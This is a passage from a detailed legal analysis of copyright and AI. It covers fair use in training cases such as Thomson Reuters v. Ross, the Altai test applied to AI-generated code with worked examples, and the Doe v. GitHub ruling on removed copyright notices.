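The Third Circuit found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in the same market. It had reached the opposite result in April 2026 in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, about a website that published technical standards lawmakers had incorporated into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) notes that the website copied the standards word for word, but that their publisher failed to prove the website had taken customers away. Ross cited that decision in its defence, but it probably hurt Ross, because Thomson Reuters had the proof that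 the publisher lacked.

A language model rarely replaces one particular book, so the California judges had to consider a wider kind of harm. Chhabria called it market dilution: a model can cheaply produce so many competing works that people buy fewer of the originals, even if no output copies anybody's expression. He thought this could often defeat fair use, but Alsup thought it did not count at all. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children to write does not enable one person to produce countless competing books in a fraction of the time.

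Chhabria's argument is stronger on the facts. Whether the law should count such harm is less clear, because copyright does not normally protect anyone from competitors who copy nothing. If courts do accept dilution, owners will have to prove it with sales figures and expert witnesses, which the thirteen authors failed to do. Unlike a publisher, a free library has no sales figures to use as evidence.

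### What the Third Circuit's ruling changes

The Authors Alliance, an American group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to state the idea. It matters for headnotes because Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and accurate and generally to follow the court's own language, which leaves them little choice of wording.

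The court answered that editors still choose which point to cover and how much background to give. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes its conclusion that these choices show the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. The ruling on originality may help open-source developers. If an 800-character summary of somebody else's opinion is original enough, a function of the same length probably is too, provided the programmer had real choices in writing it.

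The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had criticised the trial court's fair use reasoning for giving almost no explanation of why Ross differed from earlier defendants who had copied works only as an intermediate step, such as Google with its book scans. The Third Circuit did give a reason, which was that Google did not set out to replace the books. But Sag's objection still has some force, because Ross's customers saw only public documents, and a court could have said that Thomson Reuters was using copyright in its summaries to keep a rival out of a market for finding public law.

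On the other side, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision, and *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives its view. In October 2026 it also filed a brief in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York (Copyright Alliance, 2026). Citing the Ross decision, it argued that AI training has no transformative purpose and that such a purpose would not decide the case anyway. It added that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against the defendant.

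The decision gives the Alliance less than that headline suggests. Ross built a non-generative tool to replace the product it had copied. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Trial judges in California and New York do not have to follow the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

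The point about ease and necessity may be more useful to owners than the result. Music publishers had already made a similar argument in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case over the lyrics of 499 songs. Anthropic says that it has no particular need for those lyrics, which were a tiny part of its training data. The publishers reply that, if so, it has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Under that decision, a copier must justify taking a particular work when it uses the copy for much the same purpose as the original.

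A company that trained on code would face the same dilemma. If it says that no single project matters, it has trouble explaining why it needed any particular one. Its best reply is that it needs a huge body of code and could not gather enough if it left out every project whose owner might object. Ross could not make that argument because it had a free alternative.

Judge Eumi Lee had not ruled in the Concord case by late October 2026. At one hearing that month, she appeared open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

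In New York, the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI against the *New York Times*. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, distrusts the department's motives but agrees with it on the law, because he thinks a ruling against training would also threaten search engines, book scanning and the reverse engineering of software. Three weeks later, the court in Ross distinguished the book-scanning and reverse-engineering cases without casting doubt on them, which is one reason to think a ruling against training need not threaten those practices.

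### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

Bibas had also found that Ross harmed the potential market for data to train legal AI. This finding raises an old difficulty in fair use. Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission instead, so the owner has always lost a possible fee. If that loss counts as market harm, the market factor favours the owner in every case, and the reasoning is circular, because the copier owed a fee only if the use was not fair.

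Courts have tried to avoid circular reasoning about lost fees by counting them only where a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. A federal appeals court used this test in 1994 against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles although a clearing house sold permission to do so. The test works reasonably well when the market is older than the dispute. Many AI training deals, however, came after the first lawsuits, and AI companies may have signed them partly to avoid being sued. Each payment then becomes evidence that other companies should pay too.

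The Copyright Alliance argues in its New York brief that the market for training licences is now robust and that courts should count harm to it. It cites agreements that include those of the Associated Press and Axel Springer with OpenAI, the *New York Times* with Amazon, and Universal and Warner with Stability AI for music-making tools. All these licensors are large organisations. A court that accepted the argument would give the strongest claims to owners with works they can license and the staff to license them. The Copyright Office came close to this position in its 2025 report. It suggested that unlicensed training should do worse on market effect where licences are available, and that there may be no market to harm where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome.

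Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the theory. Chhabria found it circular, because if the use is transformative, the fee an owner might have charged for it does not count. The Third Circuit did not need the theory to find harm, because Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The theory also fits the facts of that case oddly. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters complained of harm to an emerging market for training data, yet had refused to sell that data to Ross. An owner may keep its work to itself, but copying then deprives it of exclusivity rather than a fee.

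There is still an argument for counting lost fees, because a licensing market may never develop if companies can train for free, and the defendant would then profit from having prevented it. Chhabria's rule also applies only if a court first finds the use transformative, so it does not protect a defendant like Ross.

### The same argument applied to GPL code

The GPL grants everybody permission at no charge, so a GPL program's author loses no licence fee when a company trains on it. The author instead asks for compliance with the copyleft condition.

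Copyleft conditions may not yet apply when a company trains a model. Version 3 of the GPL lets anyone make and run copies that they do not pass on to others, "without conditions". A company that downloads GPL code and trains on it privately can argue that the licence already permits the copying, and that it does not need fair use until it releases a model or some output containing the code. AI companies have mostly preferred to argue fair use, perhaps because relying on the licence would mean accepting its terms. But they could still use the licence argument if a court ruled that training is not fair use, so such a ruling would help novelists and songwriters much more than copyleft developers.

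Some companies release a program under the GPL and sell a separate licence to customers who want to keep their own source code private. If a court did reach the market factor for a GPL program, such a company could point to its price list and claim the lost fee. A project with hundreds of contributors usually could not, because each of them owns part of the code and nobody can sell an exception on behalf of all. This lost-fee theory would therefore treat two identical programs under the same licence differently, depending on whether one owner controlled all the rights. The inequality does not simply follow company size, since a lone developer who owns all the code could sell exceptions too.

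A copyleft author can rely on the wording of the statute, which tells judges to consider the effect on a work's "value" as well as on its market. Code is worth more to its community when others must share their changes than when they may take it and make it proprietary. The judges in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* accepted that people who give code away have interests of this kind. But they were deciding whether licence terms were conditions, and a judge weighing fair use could decline to extend their reasoning.

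Open-source developers also cannot make the authors' successful claim in *Bartz*. That claim depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, and anyone may lawfully download public code. Microsoft could make the claim if a company trained a model on leaked Windows source code.

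## When generated code infringes the code it resembles

A model's output can infringe copyright even if training the model was lawful. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that it owns a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. The defendant can still argue fair use.

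For software, American courts rely heavily on *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (Walker, 1992), a decision about two programs that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. In 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left Computer Associates for its rival Altai, taking the source code of a component called ADAPTER. He used it to write a similar component for Altai, copying about 30% of his code from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew. When Computer Associates sued in 1988, Altai locked Arney's copy away and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the component to rewrite the copied parts. They worked from a description of the operating system's services and finished in about six months. Altai admitted that Arney's version infringed and accepted an award of $364,444, but the appeals court held that the rewritten version did not infringe.

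Arney's role was much like a coding model's. He had read the code and reproduced part of it for people who had not, and they shipped it in good faith.

### Ownership and copying

Ownership is usually easy to prove. A programmer owns the copyright in code from the moment of writing it and can register it later, as Computer Associates did only after confirming its suspicions about Altai. Open-source projects with many contributors can have more trouble, because whoever sues must own the copied lines. US law also requires a human author, so a project that has accepted a lot of AI-written code may own less of its code than its maintainers assume.

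Owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so they normally prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. At this stage any similarity counts as evidence, including a shared bug, a misspelt comment or an odd number that copyright would not protect by itself. The court then considers how much protected expression the two works share.

A defendant who wrote the code independently has not infringed, however close the match. Walker noted that such independent matches are common in programming. Programmers all aim for efficiency, so an efficient structure shared by two programs may be evidence of independent work as much as of copying.

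Forgetting the source of copied work is no defence to copyright infringement. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", and held that this was still infringement. A programmer who has read a library's code and later writes something very similar runs the same risk.

### Access when the model has read nearly everything

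Access usually means a reasonable opportunity to see the work. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court made access harder to plead in 2025 because of how social media algorithms spread material. A developer who takes a function from a coding assistant may never have had a chance to see the original, even though the model may have trained on it hundreds of times.

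A developer who never saw the original could argue that the function is an independent creation. This argument is weak because someone who copies from a copy infringes the original even without having seen it. Altai's managers had not seen ADAPTER either. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), a computer scientist's attempt to define copyright protection mathematically, also treats the user as having access to the original through the model.

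An owner still has to show that the model trained on the code, and AI companies seldom publish their training data. At the start of a lawsuit, a plausible allegation is enough. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who has the combined cases against OpenAI in New York, held that a group of authors had adequately alleged copying because their complaint "squarely alleges" that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT's output was based on them. Later, the owner can demand the training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan for the image generator Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train five versions of its model into storage that the film studios'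 lawyers control. Few open-source maintainers could afford to store such a collection, let alone search it.

Proof that an AI company had access to nearly all public code is weak evidence that its model copied any one function. Some courts used to require less similarity when the evidence of access was strong, a rule that would have badly hurt AI companies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, abandoned it in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". Owners must therefore rely mainly on similarity to prove copying, and similarity is poor evidence for ordinary code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) notes that model output may overlap substantially with a reference implementation, which makes copying of anything beyond the literal text even harder to prove.

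One way to sort coincidence from copying is to compare the model with a hypothetical one that never saw the work. Cohen discusses a definition by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, called near access-freeness, which requires that for every copyrighted work c and every prompt x

P(output similar to c, given x) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(output similar to c, given x)

where P_safe is the probability for a model trained without c. If k is 3, the real model is at most eight times as likely to produce something like c. A model that never saw a long and distinctive function has almost no chance of writing it, and eight times almost nothing is still almost nothing.

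Cohen proved that this is not enough. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so a user can piece a work together over many prompts, and a single prompt that describes only the work's unprotected ideas can make the model reproduce the text word for word. His own definition compares the real model with one trained without the work or anything derived from it. A user who would be unlikely to copy the work from that model must also be unlikely to copy it from the real one. He proved that a developer can meet this definition by adding calibrated noise during training, provided that the developer first removes duplicates of each copyrighted work. Popular open-source code will usually fail that condition, since the same function appears in hundreds of repositories.

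Cohen reports a more basic legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who say it is no defence that one would have copied the work from somewhere else. The mathematics can help a careful user estimate the risk, but a court will still want to know where this output came from.

Copying may become harder to trace as companies increasingly train models on the output of other models, because they could then say that the new model was never trained on the original code. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) borrows a rule from criminal procedure, under which evidence found through an illegal search is tainted, and proposes a similar inquiry for models. A court would look at how much of the second model's training data came from the first, and whether the second gained a core capability from that data.

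### The Altai test

Even when the owner has proved copying, copyright protects only expression, and a program's expression is mixed up with a great deal that nobody can own. In 1986, in a case about software for dental laboratories, an appeals court treated the program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Judge Walker thought this was far too generous to the first company in a market. He reasoned that each subroutine is a small program with its own idea, so a court has to look at every level.

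His method has three steps. In the abstraction step, the court breaks the owner's program into levels, from individual lines of code, through modules and the connections between them, up to the program's general purpose.

At each level, the court filters out whatever copyright does not cover. It first removes ideas, along with any expression that efficiency dictates, under the merger rule that came up in the Ross case. It also removes standard elements, which are largely forced on the programmer by the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the customer's industry or common programming practice. The software developer Greenspun cites a standard library call that sends a page to a web browser, and a big company's program using a relational database. The court removes public domain material too. Open-source code is not in the public domain, since its writers keep their copyright, but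 a company that built its product partly from other people's code cannot claim those parts as its own.

In the comparison step, the court checks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important the copied part is to the owner's whole program.

Hardly any lines of the rewritten component matched ADAPTER. A few lists of parameters and some macros (single instructions that trigger a series of operations) resembled protected parts, but they contributed too little to matter. The two programs requested similar services from the operating system because the operating system required it, and their organisation charts were alike because the charts were simple and obvious. Walker expected his test to narrow protection and conceded that copyright might be a "relatively weak barrier" around the ideas behind a program's code.

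The test is awkward to use. According to Digital Law Online, a treatise on software law, the test's language is unfamiliar to the computer scientists who have to serve as experts. Five of them, including the expert whom the trial judge had appointed in Altai, wrote a brief to explain the complexities. Courts also differ in how they compare works. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit combines an objective comparison with one based on the audience's response, and Debevoise reports that two Ninth Circuit judges have sharply questioned the second comparison. Walker had already let trial judges rely on experts for software, because jurors can hear whether two songs sound alike but usually cannot read code.

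### One function and four versions of it

Here is a short function in Python that turns a number of seconds into a loose phrase for display.

```python
# Nobody believes "7 minutes ago".
def vague_age(seconds):
    minutes = seconds // 60
    for limit, phrase in [(4, "just now"),
                          (25, "a tea break ago"),
                          (100, "an hour or so ago"),
                          (600, "earlier today")]:
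        if minutes < limit:
            return phrase
    return "a while back"
```

Filtration removes the idea of showing vague ages, the division by 60 (the obvious way to get minutes), the loop over a table of limits (a stock technique) and the stock phrase "just now". It leaves the comment and the programmer's particular combination of odd cut-offs and jokey wording. Copyright does not cover short phrases individually, and a court might well call ten lines too trivial to sue over. So suppose the function belongs to a library of a hundred like it, and a model's output matches all of them in the same way.

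**A near-verbatim output.** The model returns the same lines without the comment. The output contains nearly everything that survived filtration, and the limits 25, 100 and 600 would not appear next to those phrases by chance. A court would very probably find infringement unless fair use applied.

**Renamed variables.** Renaming `vague_age` to `fuzzy_time` and `minutes` to `m` should not change the result. The names were a minor part of the expression, and the cut-offs and phrases are the same. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930, in a passage that Walker quotes, that if copyright covered only the exact text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

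**A translation.** The model writes the function in JavaScript.

```javascript
function vagueAge(seconds) {
  const steps = [[4, "just now"], [25, "a tea break ago"],
                 [100, "an hour or so ago"], [600, "earlier today"]];
  const step = steps.find(([limit]) => seconds / 60 < limit);
  return step ? step[1] : "a while back";
}
```

Hardly any lines of the translation match the original, but it keeps all the expression that survived filtration, because none of that expression depended on Python. The owner can also rely on the exclusive right to make derivative works. A court would probably find infringement here too, though this is less certain for a large program, where the owner would have to show that its structure, and not just its wording, survives filtration. If the model had also chosen new phrases and new cut-offs, the two programs would share only the loop over a table,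 which anyone may use.

**An independent solution.** Another program does the same job in its own way.

```python
def time_since(seconds):
    for size, unit in [(86400, "day"), (3600, "hour"), (60, "minute")]:
        count = seconds // size
        if count:
            return f"{count} {unit}{'s' if count > 1 else ''} ago"
    return "just now"
```

This version shares the division, the loop over a table and the words "just now" with the original, but filtration has removed all three from the comparison, so the version does not infringe. Proof that the model had trained on the original would not change that, because the code copies nothing that the author owns.

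The example flatters the owner, since I chose a function with jokes in it.

Most working code is far less distinctive. If the original had sorted a list in the textbook way, filtration would have removed almost everything, and even a word-for-word copy would probably be lawful. The Quake function lies somewhere in between, because filtration would remove both the trick and the strange constant, which is there for speed and accuracy.

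### Copying an interface

A program that uses a library depends on the names of the library's functions and the inputs each one expects. Programmers call these names and inputs the interface, and anyone who builds a compatible replacement has to copy it.

When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from the Java platform, which Oracle later bought, so that Java programmers could use commands they already knew. Google wrote its own code to carry out each command. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court decided by six votes to two that this was fair use. Justice Stephen Breyer found that all four fair-use factors favoured Google. The declarations were bound up with unprotected ideas and with the effort programmers had put into learning them, they made up 0.4% of the code in question, and Google had used them to build something new for smartphones.

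In Google v. Oracle, the Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that copyright covers declarations. It did not have to consider a replacement that competes with the original on the same machines for the same users. The decision also does not protect copying the code behind the interface, because Google wrote its own. A developer whose AI-generated library keeps an open-source library's function names therefore has a good argument for copying the names, but the decision does not support copying the rest of the library's code. AI companies also cite the case to defend training, though the Copyright Alliance argues in its New York brief that it is distinguishable.

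### The European rule

The EU's Court of Justice took a more direct route in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). SAS sells statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming bought copies of a learning edition, studied how the software behaved and wrote a rival that could run the same scripts, with no sign that it had seen the source code. The court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file formats are not forms of expression that the EU's software directive protects, because protecting functionality would let a company monopolise ideas.

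The court added that a competitor could infringe by obtaining the part of the source code that deals with the language or the file format and using it to create similar elements. This matters for AI models trained on a program's source code, which World Programming did not have. European courts can also find infringement in small extracts, and the Court of Justice has accepted that eleven words might be enough if they express the author's own creativity. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that software for catching near-exact copies will therefore miss some infringing output.

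SAS did no better on copyright in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its claim because World Programming had shown that much of the material was unprotected, and SAS had not shown what was left once the unprotected parts were filtered out. This is some evidence against the idea that copyright simply favours large owners. SAS did win about $79 million in North Carolina, but for breach of its licence agreement and for deception. Customers had to accept that agreement to get the software, whereas anyone can download public code without agreeing to much.

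### Who is liable

Infringement requires no intent, so anyone who copies or distributes protected code without permission is liable, even if they believed the code was new. Altai had to pay for Arney's copying, although its managers learned of it only from the lawsuit. The law attributes an employee's work to the employer but doesn't attribute a model's output to the company that uses it. However, a company that puts the output into its product is itself copying and distributing it.

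A US court may lower statutory damages to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. Ross tried this innocent-infringement defence over the Westlaw headnotes, but the trial judge quickly rejected it, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The defence normally fails when the copy the defendant saw carried a copyright notice. A developer who saw only the model's output saw no notice, so the defence might work better for that developer than it did for Ross.

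Cohen thinks strict liability may sometimes be unjust here, because users have no feasible general way to tell whether an output infringes. Some scholars would require volition, citing a 1995 ruling that an internet provider did not infringe merely because its system automatically copied what users posted. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) relies on the same ruling. The ruling fits an automated service much better than a developer who reads a suggestion, accepts it and publishes the result. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement, and Midjourney is already using that decision against the studios, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The more vendors succeed with such arguments, the more copyright owners will have to pursue users.

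Vendors may find it harder to avoid liability outside the United States. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) argues that a service's operator can be liable under the law of the place where a user generates the output, wherever the servers are. Early reports of a German ruling against the AI music company Suno, summarised in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), suggest that the court agreed, at least for output that people can retrieve in Germany.

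### Why novels and characters are easier to protect

Walker contrasted a story about Humpty Dumpty's fall with a recipe for scrambled eggs. A program is closer to the recipe because both are meant to get something done. A novel's plot, setting and characters have no such practical purpose, so filtration removes little of them, and a copy can infringe without repeating a sentence.

In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim against OpenAI. The plaintiffs had submitted a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein thought a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the book's feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) reproduces the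 passage in which he names setting, plot and characters as copyrightable elements. Stein left open whether the outputs might be fair use.

He had earlier reached the opposite result for ChatGPT's summaries of *New York Times* articles, which repeated facts in a different style and at a different length. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts say that news publishers who sue must show either that chatbots take their prose and not just their facts, or that the output dilutes their market. Publishers can sometimes show this. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports that a court applied the reasoning about condensed outputs to publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere.

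Like a summary of the news, a description of a program mostly conveys things copyright does not protect, in this case ideas and functions. Programmers who use the clean-room method depend on this. An AI system can therefore describe a program and write a new one from the description with little legal risk, whereas doing the same with a novel might infringe. This difference gives film studios, music publishers and bestselling authors stronger claims over AI output than programmers have, even if judges favour no one. But it weakens Microsoft's claims over its code as much as a volunteer programmer's.

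American judges have generally required copyright owners to show substantial similarity. In 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from his work, because he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to it, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, calls the trend welcome for defendants, partly because infringing outputs could undermine the argument that training is fair use.

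No US court appears to have applied the test to generated code yet. The Copilot lawsuit, whose dismissal the Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2026, was decided on other questions. The nearest case may be one that the insurance software maker Applied Systems brought against the startup Comulate. Applied accused Comulate of setting up a sham company to get into Applied's software and improve a competing AI tool. Ritti (2026) reports in *Need to boost functionality allegedly taken to extreme by AI startup* that an Illinois judge granted an injunction in February 2026 but did not endorse Applied's theory that the improvements were themselves derivative works.

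## Removed notices and broken licence terms: the Copilot case

In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and they asked to represent everyone else who had done the same. They alleged that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model from which GitHub had developed Copilot, sometimes gave customers pieces of that code without the author's name, the copyright notice or the licence terms.

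*Doe v. GitHub* is still the main American case about copyright laundering through AI, and it involves the charge in nearly its original form. The programmers relied on a less familiar law against removing copyright notices and on the argument that an open-source licence is a contract, and they did not accuse the companies of infringing copyright.

### What section 1202 forbids

Section 1202 of the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998, is the law against removing notices. It protects copyright management information, which Barry Sookman's *Generative AI litigation* (2024) describes as including a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. It therefore covers a programmer's name and the terms of an open-source licence.

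Subsection (b) forbids intentionally removing or altering this information, distributing it knowing that it has been altered, or distributing copies of a work knowing that the information has been removed. The defendant must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement (quoted in Contreras's 2026 slides). A website that crops photographers' names out of their pictures and sells the pictures as its own would be a clear case.

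### Why the programmers did not sue for infringement

The programmers' lawyers probably chose Section 1202 over ordinary infringement deliberately. They included Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, who pleaded ordinary infringement the following year for the novelists who sued Meta. One practical difference is that American owners must register a work before suing over its infringement, but not before suing under Section 1202. Few open-source programmers register their work.

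The lawyers also hoped to keep fair use out of the case. GitHub had already invoked it in public, and no court had ruled on whether it covered AI training. The programmers argued in their complaint that fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to claims under the DMCA or for breach of contract.

Then there was the money. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202, while statutory damages for infringement depend on the number of works. The complaint supposed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received just one offending suggestion. It counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing name, notice and licence terms:

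1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion

Fair use was harder to avoid than the lawyers had hoped. Removing a copyright notice breaks section 1202(b) only if the removal will help someone infringe or conceal infringement, so a finding that the copying was fair may also defeat the notice claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, then rejected their claim that Meta had stripped out the copyright notices, because there was no infringement to conceal.

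### How the claims shrank

Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face a real risk of one. In May 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, held that the programmers could not claim damages because they had not shown Copilot reproducing any of their own code. They then rewrote the complaint to include examples of Copilot doing so.

Most of the programmers' other claims failed. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists the claims Tigar dismissed in the same ruling, some of which the programmers tried to revive in later versions of the complaint.

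| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Attaching false notices; distributing altered ones (section 1202(a) and (b)(2)) | Dismissal, May 2023 |
| Fraud, false designation of origin, privacy | Dismissal, May 2023 |
| Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence, interference with contracts | Dismissal, May 2023; final dismissal of the revived claims, January 2024 |
| Removing notices; distributing copies without them (section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3)) | Final dismissal, June 2024; appeal lost, September 2026 |
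| Breach of open-source licences | Still before Tigar |
| Selling users' code in breach of GitHub's own policies | Still before Tigar |

The state-law claims in the third row failed because federal copyright law overrides any state claim that protects essentially the same rights. The programmers had not sued for infringement, and this hurt them here because their state-law claims were too similar to an infringement claim to survive. The notice claim differed in requiring proof of something that infringement does not.

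### Whether the copy has to be identical

The companies argued that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy of a work. The programmers had said in their complaint that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modification. Tigar agreed with the companies in January 2024 and dismissed the claim because of that admission, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). The programmers amended the claim, but he dismissed it for good in June.

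Tigar's rule was only about notices, and an owner who sues for infringement does not need an identical copy. The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear* therefore goes too far in concluding that copyright claims may be difficult unless AI systems regularly produce verbatim copies in normal use.

Strict identity is hard to defend as a rule about notices, though. If a company copied a thousand-line library, deleted the licence and renamed one variable, the renaming might be enough to avoid liability under Tigar's rule. The word "identical" does not appear in section 1202(b), and *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), the programmers' opening brief on appeal, argues from the statute's text, context and purpose that Congress did not require identical copies.

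Dropping the requirement altogether could make every similar work without a notice unlawful. Anyone who wrote something close to an earlier work might then owe its author credit, even though American law gives most authors no general right to be credited. In its brief to the appeals court, Authors Alliance (2025) proposed a middle position, applying the section to exact copies and large excerpts but not to new adaptations, since writing an adaptation doesn't remove a notice.

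Appeals normally wait until a case is over, but Tigar certified this question for an early appeal on 27 September 2024 (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The Ninth Circuit agreed that December to hear it.

### Who took which side

Some of the country's largest copyright owners supported the programmers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists a joint brief from the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international publishers' association. Chatbots can reproduce books and articles, like code, without their notices. If the programmers had won, news organisations and publishers would have had the same claim and far more money to pursue it.

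Two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), supported the companies. So did the Authors Alliance and two groups that campaign for internet users, the EFF and Public Knowledge. No open-source organisation filed a brief for either side.

Although the EFF is known as an ally of free software, it opposed the programmers' claim because it feared they would create a free-standing right of attribution that Congress had never passed. After the ruling, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, wrote for the EFF that the programmers had tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability, and he called the ruling a win for programmers.

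The trade groups warned that ordinary internet users remove copyright information when they make memes or edit pictures, and that AI services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day (CCIA, 2025). The warning about memes was exaggerated, since someone who shares a meme seldom has reason to think the missing notice will help anyone infringe. The worry about scale was better founded, because even a very low error rate across that many queries would produce enormous damages at $2,500 a violation, as the programmers' own $9 billion calculation showed.

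### The ruling of September 2026

A three-judge panel heard the appeal in February 2026 and decided it on 16 September. Judge Eric Miller wrote the opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026).

**Standing.** The judges first had to decide whether the programmers had enough at stake to sue. Miller sounded doubtful at the hearing. According to Courthouse News, he told their lawyer that they needed to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. But in the opinion he held that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. They had given examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of code by the programmers who wanted to represent the class, and they alleged that the risk increased as the model grew. It apparently did not matter that these programmers give their code away and could lose no sales.

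Under the programmers' "output" theory, Copilot removes a notice whenever it reproduces their code without one. The judges disagreed because a person can only remove or alter a notice by acting on a copy that already has it. Copilot uses statistical patterns to predict the most likely continuation of a prompt, and the judges regarded the result as a new work that never carried a notice. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes their statement that someone who creates such a work and leaves the information out "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

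The judges therefore did not make the claim depend on how closely the two works match. The companies had argued for this on appeal, calling the identicality requirement a straw man and saying the issue was whether anyone had removed a notice. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the resulting test, under which it is not enough for a plaintiff to show that "a similar or derivative work does not include" the information. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice. This is a better rule than Tigar's because a company that deletes a licence and renames one variable should now lose.

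The weak point in the reasoning is the phrase "new works". When a model reproduces somebody's function line for line, the result would ordinarily be a copy under copyright law, as the Munich court held for song lyrics. The Ninth Circuit would probably answer that copying a work is different from removing information from it. A person who recites a poem from memory without naming the poet may infringe the copyright, but has not removed the poet's name from anything. That is a fair reading of "remove". But it also means that an AI company can avoid liability under section 1202(b) for its model's output even when that output matches the original word for word, which is what many programmers will say they meant by laundering.

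The "input" theory is that the companies removed the name earlier, while preparing the code or training the model. The programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, told the judges in February that the defendants had "trained these programs to ignore or remove" the information. The judges declined to consider this argument, holding that the programmers had forfeited it by not properly raising it before Tigar. They wrote that the complaint "is not about training".

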